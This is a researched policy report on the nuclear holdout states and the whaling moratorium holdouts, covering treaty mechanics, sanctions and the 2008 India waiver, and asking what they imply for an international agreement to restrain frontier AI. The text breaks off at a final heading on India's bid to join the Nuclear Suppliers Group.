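# Holdout states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the whaling moratorium as precedents for AI

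## What are the two regimes, and which states stayed outside them?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the moratorium on commercial whaling are international agreements under which most states gave up something that a few capable states would not. The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and all three have nuclear weapons. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which sets the rules for whaling under a 1946 convention, voted in 1982 to cut commercial catches to zero. Norway, Iceland and Japan kept hunting whales. "Holdout" here means a state that carries on with the restricted activity, either from outside the agreement or as a member exempt from its central rule.

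Both agreements remain in force despite these refusals. Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, counted 191 parties to the NPT and judged it a success overall, though a highly fragile one. In 2024, 37 IWC governments voted to affirm the moratorium and 12 voted against, according to *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, a press release from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency.

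An AI restraint agreement, meaning one between states to halt, slow or cap the development of the most capable AI systems, would probably be refused by some capable states, so it matters whether such agreements can last without them. A state that stayed out could free-ride, benefiting from the others' restraint without restraining itself. It might also use their pause to overtake them. How far the nuclear and whaling cases can guide an AI agreement depends on what each regime required of its members and how states could avoid those requirements.

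### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet this definition. Every other state counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons.

In the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by UNODA (the United Nations disarmament office), the two classes of state make different promises. The nuclear-weapon states undertake in Article I not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. The non-nuclear-weapon states undertake in Article II not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. To verify the second promise, Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states, but not the nuclear-weapon states, to accept safeguards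 on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. These safeguards are accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

In exchange, all parties have a right under Article IV to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those with the technology promise to share it. Under Article VI, every party promises to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament. Most states forswore the bomb and the nuclear-weapon states promised eventually to disarm, an exchange that Hanson calls the treaty's "grand bargain". The original non-nuclear-weapon parties had to open talks on their safeguards agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to have the agreements in force within eighteen months after that. Article VI, by contrast, has no timetable, as Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview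 Philanthropy, noted in the magazine Asterisk in 2023.

One clause of Article III affects states outside the treaty. Parties may not supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. This rule binds most of the possible suppliers of India, Pakistan and Israel, even though those three states have no obligations under the treaty.

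A party may also leave under Article X by giving three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have jeopardized its supreme interests. The departing state judges for itself whether such events have occurred. Only North Korea has left, and it went on to develop nuclear weapons. Article X also left the treaty's duration to be decided after twenty-five years, and in May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

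India, Pakistan and Israel could join the treaty only as non-nuclear-weapon states, because none of them had exploded a device before the cut-off date. Israel built its first bomb in secret in 1967, by Robichaud's account, India first tested a device in 1974, and Pakistan acquired a bomb later still. To join, they would have to stop making weapons and open their nuclear material to inspectors, which in practice means disarming. South Africa did this, dismantling its six warheads in 1989 and joining two years later. France and China also stayed out at first, but they had tested in 1960 and 1964, so they kept their arsenals when they joined in 1992.

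Changing the date would require an amendment, which Article VIII makes close to impossible. A majority of all the parties must approve it, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Even then, the amendment binds only the parties that ratify it.

Staying out of the treaty was more common in 1968 than it is now. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty that June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the American Society of International Law's reprint, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The IAEA's list of the votes shows that India, France, Argentina and Brazil abstained. Robichaud's Asterisk essay names eight states that declined to join at first, several of them with active weapons programmes. Five of the eight have since joined. Hanson lists four states outside the treaty today: India, Pakistan, Israel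 and North Korea. South Sudan, independent since 2011, has not joined either, but it has no nuclear weapons, so it is a non-party but not a holdout.

### The whaling convention and the vote of 1982

Fifteen governments concluded the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* in Washington in December 1946. Its preamble, as printed in Statutes at Large (the official collection of United States laws and treaties), gives the purpose as conserving whale stocks to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The convention has fixed articles and a Schedule of working rules that the IWC can change, such as seasons, size limits and catch limits. Each member has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but under Article III a change to the Schedule needs three-quarters of the members voting. Article V requires changes to be based on scientific findings and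 to take the interests of the whaling industry into account.

Even a three-quarters majority cannot bind an unwilling member. Once the IWC has notified governments of a new rule, they have ninety days to object. A single objection suspends the rule for everyone for another ninety days, which gives other governments time to object too if they do not want to be bound when the objector is not. After that, the rule binds every member except the objectors, who remain exempt unless they choose to withdraw their objections.

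The convention gives governments two further ways to avoid its restrictions. Article VIII lets any government license its nationals to kill whales for scientific research "notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention". The government sets the number itself and need only report the permit to the IWC. The carcasses must be processed as far as practicable, and the government decides what happens to the proceeds. Under Article XI, a member can leave on 30 June of any year without stating a reason if it gives notice by 1 January. Governments also do most of the enforcement. Under the original Schedule, each government appointed and paid the inspectors on its own factory ships, whereas the NPT gives inspection to an international agency.

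By 1982 many members of the IWC had no whaling industry, and opponents of whaling had enough votes for the required three-quarters majority. A staff report in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982) describes how anti-whaling governments united that July in Brighton, England, behind a proposal from Seychelles, one of five on the agenda to end or suspend whaling. The proposal passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. It needed 24 votes, three-quarters of the 32 cast for or against. The seven opponents were Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, an encyclopedia article.

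The Seychelles text set the catch limit for every commercially hunted stock at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season, without explicitly declaring a ban. The reason, according to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs report, was that the whaling states would then have to win a three-quarters majority for each stock separately to resume hunting. The three-year delay and the generous quotas for 1983, only about 2,000 whales below the existing limit of some 14,000, were part of a compromise, because some governments feared that the whaling nations would otherwise walk out together. Norway and Japan argued in the debate that the decision lacked the scientific basis that Article V requires, and Norway's commissioner warned that Norway would object if it passed.

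The decision became paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule. It includes a promise to review the zero catch limits by 1990 and consider setting others, so on paper the moratorium was provisional. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, distinguish three types of moratoria: those that allow time to assess and manage a risk, those that mark a position in a conflict of principle, and those that serve as bargaining aids. The 1982 wording fits the first type. By 1993, though, the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand were arguing that whaling should never resume, according to EBSCO. Data on whale numbers are much less likely to settle a dispute over that principle.

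### The legal positions of the holdouts

The six holdouts reached their exemptions by different routes.

| Route | State | Why the central rule does not bind it |
|---|---|---|
| Never joined | India, Pakistan, Israel | The NPT binds only its parties |
| Objected | Norway | It objected to the moratorium in 1982 and has not withdrawn the objection |
| Left and returned with a reservation | Iceland | It left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002, excluding paragraph 10(e) |
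| Used the research exemption, then left | Japan | It issued Article VIII permits while a member, and has been a non-party since 2019 |

Norway has the simplest position of the three states that EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) names as still whaling commercially, the others being Japan and Iceland. It objected to the moratorium within the period allowed and never withdrew its objection, so the moratorium does not bind it. Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union also objected in time. The notes to the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2015) record that Peru withdrew its objection in 1983 and that Japan withdrew its own in stages during 1987 and 1988. Russia has kept the Soviet objection, so the moratorium does not bind it either, but EIA does not list it as still whaling commercially.

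After withdrawing its objection, Japan relied on research permits to continue whaling. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice found by twelve votes to four that the permits for Japan's Antarctic programme fell outside the research exemption in Article VIII. Japan announced its withdrawal from the convention in December 2018, just in time to leave by the following summer.

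Iceland's route is the most contested. It voted against the moratorium but lodged no objection in time, a point that Portugal made against it twenty years later. Iceland then left the convention and rejoined with a reservation, a statement that exempts a state from one of a treaty's rules when it joins. This gave Iceland the freedom it could have had in 1982 by sending a letter of objection. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the regulation of whaling* lists nineteen governments that objected to the reservation. Several of them, including the United States, still accepted that the convention was in force between themselves and Iceland, but Italy, Mexico and New Zealand did not. Norway answered that the IWC had already voted to accept Iceland's return and that the objections had no legal effect.

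The whaling convention allowed a state to refuse the central rule and remain a member. Norway and Iceland are still IWC members, with a vote and a duty to report on their whaling. The NPT has no objection procedure, so a state that wanted to keep the bomb after 1967 had to stay out. India, Pakistan and Israel did so, and they have neither duties under the treaty nor a vote at its conferences.

### What an AI agreement would limit

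An AI restraint agreement would apply to frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Its most ambitious versions would aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all or nearly all mental tasks. Capability is hard to inspect directly, so inspectors need something they can find and count. In the nuclear regime, they have highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which come only from specialised plants. Robichaud's Asterisk essay identified computing power as the likeliest equivalent for AI, since training a leading model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 and needed clusters of servers that outsiders can locate and observe. The usual objects of control are therefore the specialised chips in those clusters and the training compute they supply, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Chips are physical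 goods that few companies can make, whereas software is easy to copy. Compute is still a rough measure, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Robichaud also pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a cluster is being used for good or harm, and that a civilian system could be as dangerous as a military one. The NPT's bargain rests on separating peaceful uses from weapons, so an AI agreement would need a different basis for deciding what to restrict.

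## Why did India, Pakistan and Israel refuse the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and what did refusal cost them?

India, Pakistan and Israel each faced a hostile neighbour and valued the option of a nuclear weapon more than the benefits of the treaty. Refusal brought India and Pakistan decades of export controls and, at times, American sanctions. Israel met almost no penalty, because it kept its weapons secret and the United States chose not to press the matter.

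### India: China and the charge of discrimination

China beat India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear device in October 1964. The NPT's 1967 cut-off date therefore allowed China to join as a nuclear-weapon state but would have required India to renounce the bomb. According to the Stimson Center (2018), India has refused to join for half a century on the ground that the treaty is biased and splits the world into nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". This public objection is hard to separate from India's fear of China, the state that worried it most and one of the five that the treaty favoured.

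India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. It did not test again until 11 and 13 May 1998, when it set off five devices and no longer claimed a peaceful purpose. Perkovich (2004), in *Strengthening non-proliferation rules and norms*, noted that India and Pakistan both proclaimed themselves nuclear-weapon states and were pressing other governments to lift their technology embargoes.

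India has since come to support the treaty's aims but is no closer to joining. In October 2017 its disarmament ambassador told a UN committee that the question of India joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state "does not arise", and in the same statement supported full implementation of the NPT by its parties. Tasleem, in *Non-NPT Nuclear-Armed States and the NPT*, argues that all the holdouts want other states to accept their weapons as legitimate and therefore give "lip service" to the health of the regime.

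### Pakistan: matching India

In December 1971 Pakistan lost a war with India, and East Pakistan, home to more than half the country's population, became Bangladesh. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto took power days later and started a nuclear weapons programme early in 1972, two years before India's first test. In an Asterisk essay, Robichaud uses Bhutto's remark that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" to get the bomb as the example of a government willing to accept almost any hardship.

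Pakistan did not itself object to the treaty's cut-off date. From the late 1970s it offered to join if India would join at the same time. India, which was also concerned about China, declined, so Pakistan gave up little by making the offer. When India tested in May 1998, Pakistan followed within three weeks, announcing six tests on 28 and 30 May. Its representative told the UN Security Council that Pakistan had to test to restore the strategic balance. Pakistan still bases its position on India's. According to Tasleem, it wants to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which coordinates limits on nuclear exports, but it will concede no more than India would for membership.

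### Israel and the understanding of 1969

Israel had fought its Arab neighbours in 1948, 1956 and 1967, and saw the bomb as insurance against destruction. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in a July 1969 memorandum that the Israelis were among the few peoples "whose survival is genuinely threatened" (quoted in History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*). He added that this made them more likely than almost any other country to use nuclear weapons.

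Israel has never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons, but since the mid-1960s it has said that it will not be the first to "introduce" them into the Middle East. In late 1968 the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told Paul Warnke, the Pentagon official negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets to Israel, that in his personal view a state introduced a weapon only by testing it or publicly acknowledging it. Warnke replied that having all the physical parts was enough. According to *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 ...* (Burr and Cohen, 2014), a collection of declassified papers, each government kept its own definition in the letters that completed the sale.

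When Nixon took office in January 1969, most of the senior officials who knew of Israel's nuclear program wanted to act on it. The State and Defense departments agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and stop work on weapons, but disagreed about how hard to push. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, warned that failing to press Israel would draw the United States into "a conspiracy with Israel". The obvious way to apply pressure was to withhold the Phantom jets that had not yet been delivered. Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes* reports that a Kissinger memorandum advised that the Israelis would not take Washington seriously unless it was ready to withhold something they badly needed. Nixon would not withhold the jets. In July, Packard and a State Department colleague asked Rabin what the pledge meant, whether Israel would sign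 the treaty and what missiles it planned. Rabin put off answering until Prime Minister Golda Meir's visit in September.

Nixon and Meir met alone on 26 September 1969. Neither country's archives appear to hold a record of what they agreed, so historians have had to infer the terms from what officials did and wrote afterwards. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) concludes that Meir probably promised no test, no declaration and no visible sign of a weapon, and that the White House then stopped pressing. Several later events support this reading:

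- In October Rabin answered that Israel would not become a nuclear power and would decide about the treaty after its elections.
- In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of the Nixon–Meir conversation, Israel had no intention of signing.
- The White House ended the secret annual visits by American experts to the Israeli reactor at Dimona, without telling the officials who arranged them. One was still trying to schedule a visit in June 1970.

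Washington knew about Israel's nuclear program when it made this arrangement. A July 1969 memorandum to Nixon, described by The Washington Times (2009), estimated that Israel would have ten nuclear-armed missiles by the end of 1970. But the United States was about to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an open Israeli arsenal would have forced it either to punish an ally or to excuse one in public. Kissinger's July memorandum suggested that Washington's real aim was to keep Israel's possession from becoming "an established international fact". Burr and Cohen caution that nobody knows whether Nixon saw that version, but the policy that followed was close to it.

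The silence continued under later presidents. In 1975 the State Department declined to tell Congress that Israel certainly had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced of it, because officials feared the reaction in the Middle East and among allies. When Congress later passed a law that punished nuclear tests, Israel's silence meant that no president had to decide whether to apply it. Tasleem calls this freedom from pressure a luxury that India and Pakistan do not have.

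### How India's test tightened the rules for everyone

India made the plutonium for its 1974 device in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test therefore showed exporters that civilian nuclear trade could help a state build a bomb. It also alarmed intelligence agencies. According to the Asterisk essay, the US Central Intelligence Agency had expected only one new nuclear power in the following decade before the test, but a year afterward it listed ten candidates.

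Canada broke off nuclear cooperation with India. In the same year, a group of exporting states agreed on a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. The main suppliers also began meeting in London to set voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports, and this "London Club" became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its advantage over the NPT was that it could include France, a major exporter that had not yet joined the treaty.

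The new guidelines applied to sales to all non-nuclear-weapon states, not only to India. Suppliers became especially wary of selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, because such plants can make bomb material as well as reactor fuel. States that had joined the NPT expecting help with peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV found some of that technology harder to buy because of what a non-party had done.

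The United States went further on its own with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which made "full-scope" safeguards, covering all of a country's nuclear material, a condition of American nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. India refused these safeguards, so American fuel deliveries to its power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, ended in the early 1980s. France took over the supply, and the reactors kept running. As long as one capable supplier had weaker rules, a cut-off by another was mostly an inconvenience. The NSG closed much of this gap in 1992, when it also made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, and it applied that condition to India until granting a waiver in 2008. Pakistan got around many of the controls by buying parts covertly through the network of the engineer A. Q. Khan.

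### American sanctions and their waivers

Besides limiting exports, Congress passed three laws, each named after its sponsor, that cut off aid to states building nuclear weapons. *Confrontation and Retreat* (Hathaway, 2000) sets out their terms.

| Law | Trigger | Use against the holdouts | How it gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington amendment (1976) | Trade in uranium enrichment equipment outside safeguards | Pakistan, 1979 | Presidents waived it for Pakistan from 1982 to 1990 and again by 2001 |
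| Glenn amendment (1977) | A nuclear test by a non-nuclear-weapon state | India and Pakistan, May 1998 | Partial waivers from 1998, full waiver in 2001 |
| Pressler amendment (1985) | The president cannot certify that Pakistan has no nuclear device | Pakistan, October 1990 | Congress exempted most economic aid in 1995; the president waived the rest by 2001 |

President Carter found Pakistan in breach of the Symington amendment in 1979 because it was secretly building an enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. From 1982, presidential waivers allowed American aid to continue while the enrichment programme went on. The Pressler amendment then required the president to certify every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its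 getting one. Presidents did so until October 1990, when George H. W. Bush could not. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan the year before had removed the main American reason for tolerating the programme, but the programme had also advanced, so the withdrawal may not be the whole explanation.

Because of the 1990 cut-off, the United States could not deliver 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had bought. President Clinton agreed to compensate Pakistan only after the 1998 tests, with $325 million in cash and $140 million in goods.

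India's tests in May 1998 triggered the Glenn amendment for the first time. The law uses the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, so it covered India and Pakistan even though neither had signed the treaty. It required the president to end most aid, arms sales and government credit, to oppose loans from international lenders such as the World Bank, and to stop American banks from lending to the two governments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, the president could delay the sanctions for 30 days but could not waive them, and the law had no procedure for ending them.

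Congress began dismantling the sanctions within two months. Pakistan was the biggest foreign buyer of American white wheat, and without export credit American farmers would have missed a wheat auction there in mid-July. The Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm credits, in time for the sale. In October 1998 Congress let the president waive most of the economic sanctions for a year, and in October 1999 it gave him indefinite power to waive all three sanctions laws for both countries. Pakistan's army overthrew the elected government while the 1999 bill was awaiting its final vote, but hardly anyone in Congress mentioned the coup.

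Hathaway's article, published by the Arms Control Association, attributes the retreat to farm interests, businesses with hopes for the Indian market, and the growing influence of Indian-Americans, whose numbers had more than tripled since 1980. By mid-1999 more than a quarter of the House of Representatives belonged to a caucus on India. There was also a strategic argument against sanctions. Senator Richard Lugar observed that the threat of them had not deterred India or Pakistan from testing, and worried that imposing them could destabilise a nuclear-armed Pakistan.

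In the summer of 2001, officials and members of Congress were already calling for an end to the remaining sanctions, mainly to benefit India. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and President George W. Bush waived the remaining sanctions on both countries. Some limits on aid to Pakistan stayed in place, but these were imposed because of its military coup and its debts.

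### The Security Council's response

In June 1998 the Security Council condemned India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests (United Nations, *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted*, 1998). It demanded that both countries stop testing, called on them to end their weapons and ballistic missile programmes and stop making material for bombs, and urged them to join the NPT "without delay and without conditions". It also recalled that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

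The resolution contained no sanctions. Russia's representative, who had called the economic sanctions on India and Pakistan unjustified, welcomed this. Gambia's representative argued that having one set of rules for some states and another for others was untenable. India had made the same complaint since 1968. Iran's foreign minister criticised Israel for refusing the treaty, but the Council named only India and Pakistan and included Israel in a general appeal to "all other States" that had not joined.

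Neither India nor Pakistan has announced a nuclear test since May 1998, but they have ignored most of the other requests. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that in January 2026 India had about 190 warheads, Pakistan about 170 and Israel about 90, together under 4 percent of the world's 12,187. India's stockpile grew slightly in 2025, while the other two probably stayed level. India and Pakistan are both working on missiles that can carry several warheads, and India may have begun putting a few warheads on a submarine for occasional patrols.

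### Did the penalties work?

Economists who studied the 1998 sanctions disagree about how much they hurt. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) used a model of world trade to estimate that reimposing them in full would cost India $320 million, Pakistan $57 million and the United States itself $161 million. The Indian government estimated India's loss in 1998 at about $1.5 billion. The Indian and Pakistani economies still grew by more than 5 percent that year.

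Morrow and Carriere (1999), in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, found that the sanctions did modest harm to India and had a "sizeable" effect on Pakistan. They examined financial flows as well as trade, and other governments' actions as well as the United States'. Fourteen countries suspended aid, though only Japan's cuts were large, including $1.2 billion in cancelled loans to India. The Group of Eight also agreed to delay new World Bank and International Monetary Fund (IMF) loans, except those for basic human needs. The United States could not have done this alone, since it held less than 18 percent of the votes in those institutions. Investors also became more cautious, and India's net capital inflow from April to June 1998 was $4.2 billion lower than a year before, about 1 percent of its GDP.

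India absorbed the loss by selling more than $4 billion of bonds to Indians living abroad. Pakistan had fewer alternatives and depended on quick IMF loans. No other country copied the American limits on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). American exports to India barely fell in 1998 and were growing again by 1999.

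The penalties for staying outside the treaty clearly hurt at least India and Pakistan, since both were still asking other states to lift their technology embargoes six years after the tests. The evidence that penalties slowed the weapons programmes is weaker. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that export controls made building a bomb slower, riskier and more expensive, which is plausible for Pakistan because it had to buy so much of its equipment abroad and in secret. India's 24-year pause in testing is weak evidence that the threat of sanctions worked, because Hathaway describes the pause as self-imposed and India ended it when the Glenn amendment was at its strictest.

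Pakistan's decision is a better test, because its leaders saw India sanctioned and still tested their own weapons two weeks later. The Pressler amendment had already stopped most American aid to Pakistan, however, so the Glenn amendment had little left to cut. Morrow and Carriere declined to judge whether the 1998 sanctions could have changed either country's policy, because the United States eased them too soon to tell. No penalty made any of the three countries give up its weapons. Israel agreed to limits on testing and disclosure in 1969, but it did so in exchange for an end to pressure.

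Judging sanctions only by these three countries may still understate their effect. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that since the late 1970s, when American laws made the threat credible, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. These successes are hard to see because governments deterred by the threat never have sanctions imposed on them. Sanctioned governments are mostly those that had already decided to endure them. India, Pakistan and Israel had all begun their programmes before the threat existed, so their refusal to stop is poor evidence about whether it deterred other states.

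## How did India gain nuclear trade without joining the treaty?

Between 2005 and 2008 the United States persuaded the other nuclear exporters to exempt India from their main restriction. India did not have to join the NPT or give up any weapons. In return it opened more of its civilian reactors to inspectors, adopted the exporters' rules and repeated its pledge not to test. Pakistan and Israel have never received the same offer.

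### The 2005 statement and the separation plan

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the bargain on 18 July 2005. In their *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), which the Arms Control Association reprinted, Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies to change international rules, so that India could have "full civil nuclear energy cooperation". Singh made several promises in return. India would:

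- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards
- sign an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider powers to investigate
- continue its pause in nuclear testing
- support a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs
- match its export controls to those of the NSG, and not sell enrichment or reprocessing (plutonium-separating) technology to states that lacked it

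Each government reassured its own critics. According to the Arms Control Association, the American official Nicholas Burns told reporters the next day that the United States was not recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state, and Singh told parliament that nothing in the statement limited India's weapons programme. Both were right, because India's status under the treaty did not change and it remained as free to build bombs as before.

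India published its separation plan in March 2006. In *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), the Ministry of External Affairs offered safeguards on 14 of the 22 power reactors then running or under construction, to be phased in by 2014. This would raise the safeguarded share of the 22 reactors' capacity from 19 to 65 percent. According to Arms Control Today's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal*, six of the 14 already had safeguards or were due to get them, so the plan extended safeguards to eight more.

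The other eight power reactors stayed outside safeguards, as did two fast breeder reactors, which produce plutonium as they run. India kept the sole right to decide whether any future reactor was civilian. It also excluded facilities that did no military work but stood on a military site. India did make one concession that affected its weapons programme. It agreed that in 2010 it would shut down CIRUS, the reactor that produced the plutonium for its 1974 test.

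The United States promised to help India build a reserve of fuel. If supplies stopped, the two governments would call on countries such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. India wanted protection against another cut-off like the one at Tarapur.

The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that the plan fell short of full-scope safeguards, the existing standard of assurance that trade would not help a country make weapons. It also reported experts' view that the types of facilities left outside safeguards mattered as well as the number.

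### The Hyde Act and the IAEA agreement

In December 2006, Congress passed the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006*, which let the president exempt India from the full-scope safeguards requirement once he certified that India had met conditions including a credible separation plan, permanent safeguards on the civilian facilities and substantial progress towards an Additional Protocol. The NSG also had to agree by consensus.

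The Act also limited the trade. Exports would end if an Indian person or company made a significant transfer of nuclear or missile technology in breach of international guidelines, though the president could override this. The Act made it American policy to stop other suppliers from stepping in, as France had done at Tarapur, if the United States cut India off.

American law already required nuclear trade to stop if India tested a nuclear device, unless the president intervened. This was hard to reconcile with the fuel promises. In January 2008 the Bush administration told a House committee that the promises were not meant to protect India from the consequences of a test. The committee's chairman released the answer that September, and Singh's opponents accused him of misleading them, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*.

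The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. The agreement applied only to facilities that India chose to list, and India had not yet filed the list when the exporters met to vote.

### The waiver of September 2008

The NSG had 45 members and decided by consensus, so any one of them could have stopped the deal. A first meeting in August ended without agreement. When the group met again in Vienna on 4 September, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the opposition. They wanted to end trade automatically if India conducted a nuclear test and to ban the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India. India demanded an exemption without conditions.

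The meeting ran into a third day. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated the pledge not to test, which the reluctant governments could cite to justify agreeing. Austria, Ireland and, by most accounts, New Zealand held out longest, although Pacific Forum (2019) reports that New Zealand gave way earlier. China's role is less clear. A senior Indian official told Varadarajan (2008), a journalist at The Hindu, that China's delegation raised no specific objection but said it needed time to get clearance from Beijing. Pacific Forum mentions reports that China was encouraging the last objectors.

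The group adopted the waiver on 6 September. The *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) allows members to sell India nuclear fuel, reactors and dual-use equipment, but only for civilian facilities under safeguards. Members must tell one another about the transfers they approve. The chair consults India about changes to the group's rules, but India has no vote on them.

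The group approved the waiver without the automatic cut-off the objectors wanted, and one diplomat told Reuters that the decision met with "complete silence" in the room. The waiver is "based on" India's commitments, including the pause in testing, and any member can call for consultations. New Zealand declared that it expected the waiver to become void if India tested, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. But the group works by consensus, so a single member could block a collective cut-off, leaving each supplier to decide for itself whether to stop trade.

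The objectors later got part of what they wanted when the NSG made NPT membership a condition of all enrichment and reprocessing sales in 2011. The United States had persuaded them to drop the ban on such sales partly because the NSG was already negotiating general criteria, and one draft included that condition. Congress approved the American agreement with India within weeks of the waiver, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate.

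### Did the deal help non-proliferation?

Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, called the waiver a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework". Supporters argued that inspectors would see more of India's reactors, that India would follow the exporters' rules, and that a holdout with a good record on exports deserved some reward. India has largely kept its specific promises, though several required little of it.

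| India's promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on 14 power reactors by 2014 | India met the deadline |
| No nuclear tests | India has announced none since 1998, but has not signed the treaty banning all tests |
| Support for a treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | No treaty exists, and India went on producing the material |
| Export controls in line with international lists | India adopted them, and later joined the export-control groups for missiles (2016) and for conventional arms and dual-use goods (2017) |

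The additional inspections show that India is not diverting material from the inspected reactors, but they do not limit what it makes elsewhere. The Arms Control Association called India's Additional Protocol largely symbolic for the same reason.

Export controls are the stronger part of the case, because a state outside the NPT has not promised under the treaty to keep weapons technology from others. But the deal cannot fully explain India's controls, since India passed its main export-control law in May 2005, two months before the joint statement. By March 2006, its foreign ministry listed the new controls among commitments already fulfilled. The prospect of trade may still have encouraged the law, because the two governments had been discussing closer technological cooperation since January 2004.

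The main objection concerned uranium. India has too little of its own for its power programme, and Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, argued that imported fuel, even if used only in civilian reactors, would free India's domestic uranium for bombs. He also argued that Pakistan would respond by building more bombs itself.

Both arsenals have grown since, which fits Kimball's prediction, but both countries were already building weapons before the waiver, and the growth alone does not show how much came from the freed uranium. Imports could also free only part of India's domestic uranium, because the reactors outside safeguards cannot use imported fuel.

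Critics also warned that the deal would lead other states to think they could gain by staying out of the treaty. A spokesman for India's ruling party, quoted by Tasleem, boasted that India had gained civil nuclear commerce "on very much its own terms" without signing the NPT or compromising on weapons. According to Tasleem, the deal encouraged the other holdouts to seek recognition and trade outside the treaty, and Israel's interest in nuclear cooperation visibly grew. Prasad (2026), in *The NPT in the Third Nuclear Age*, argues that the partial acceptance of all three holdouts has led many non-nuclear-weapon states to see the treaty as entrenching discrimination. But no party has left the treaty to seek India's terms, which would require it to build a bomb and then find a patron willing to spend three years changing the rules for it.

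### China's reactor sales to Pakistan

Pakistan got reactors without a waiver. Before it joined the NSG in 2004, China had agreed to build two power reactors at Chashma, in Punjab. Membership committed China to the full-scope safeguards rule, which Pakistan does not meet. China nevertheless supplied two more reactors at Chashma, arguing that its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. It then supplied two much larger ones at Karachi, the second of which started up in 2022. The reactors themselves are under IAEA safeguards.

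India's exemption cannot have caused China's nuclear trade with Pakistan, which began in the 1990s. It probably made the later sales harder to oppose, since the governments that might have objected had just set the same rule aside for India. Tasleem notes that the Chinese reactors help with Pakistan's energy shortage but do not bring the international recognition it hopes to gain by joining the NSG.

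### India's bid to join the NSG

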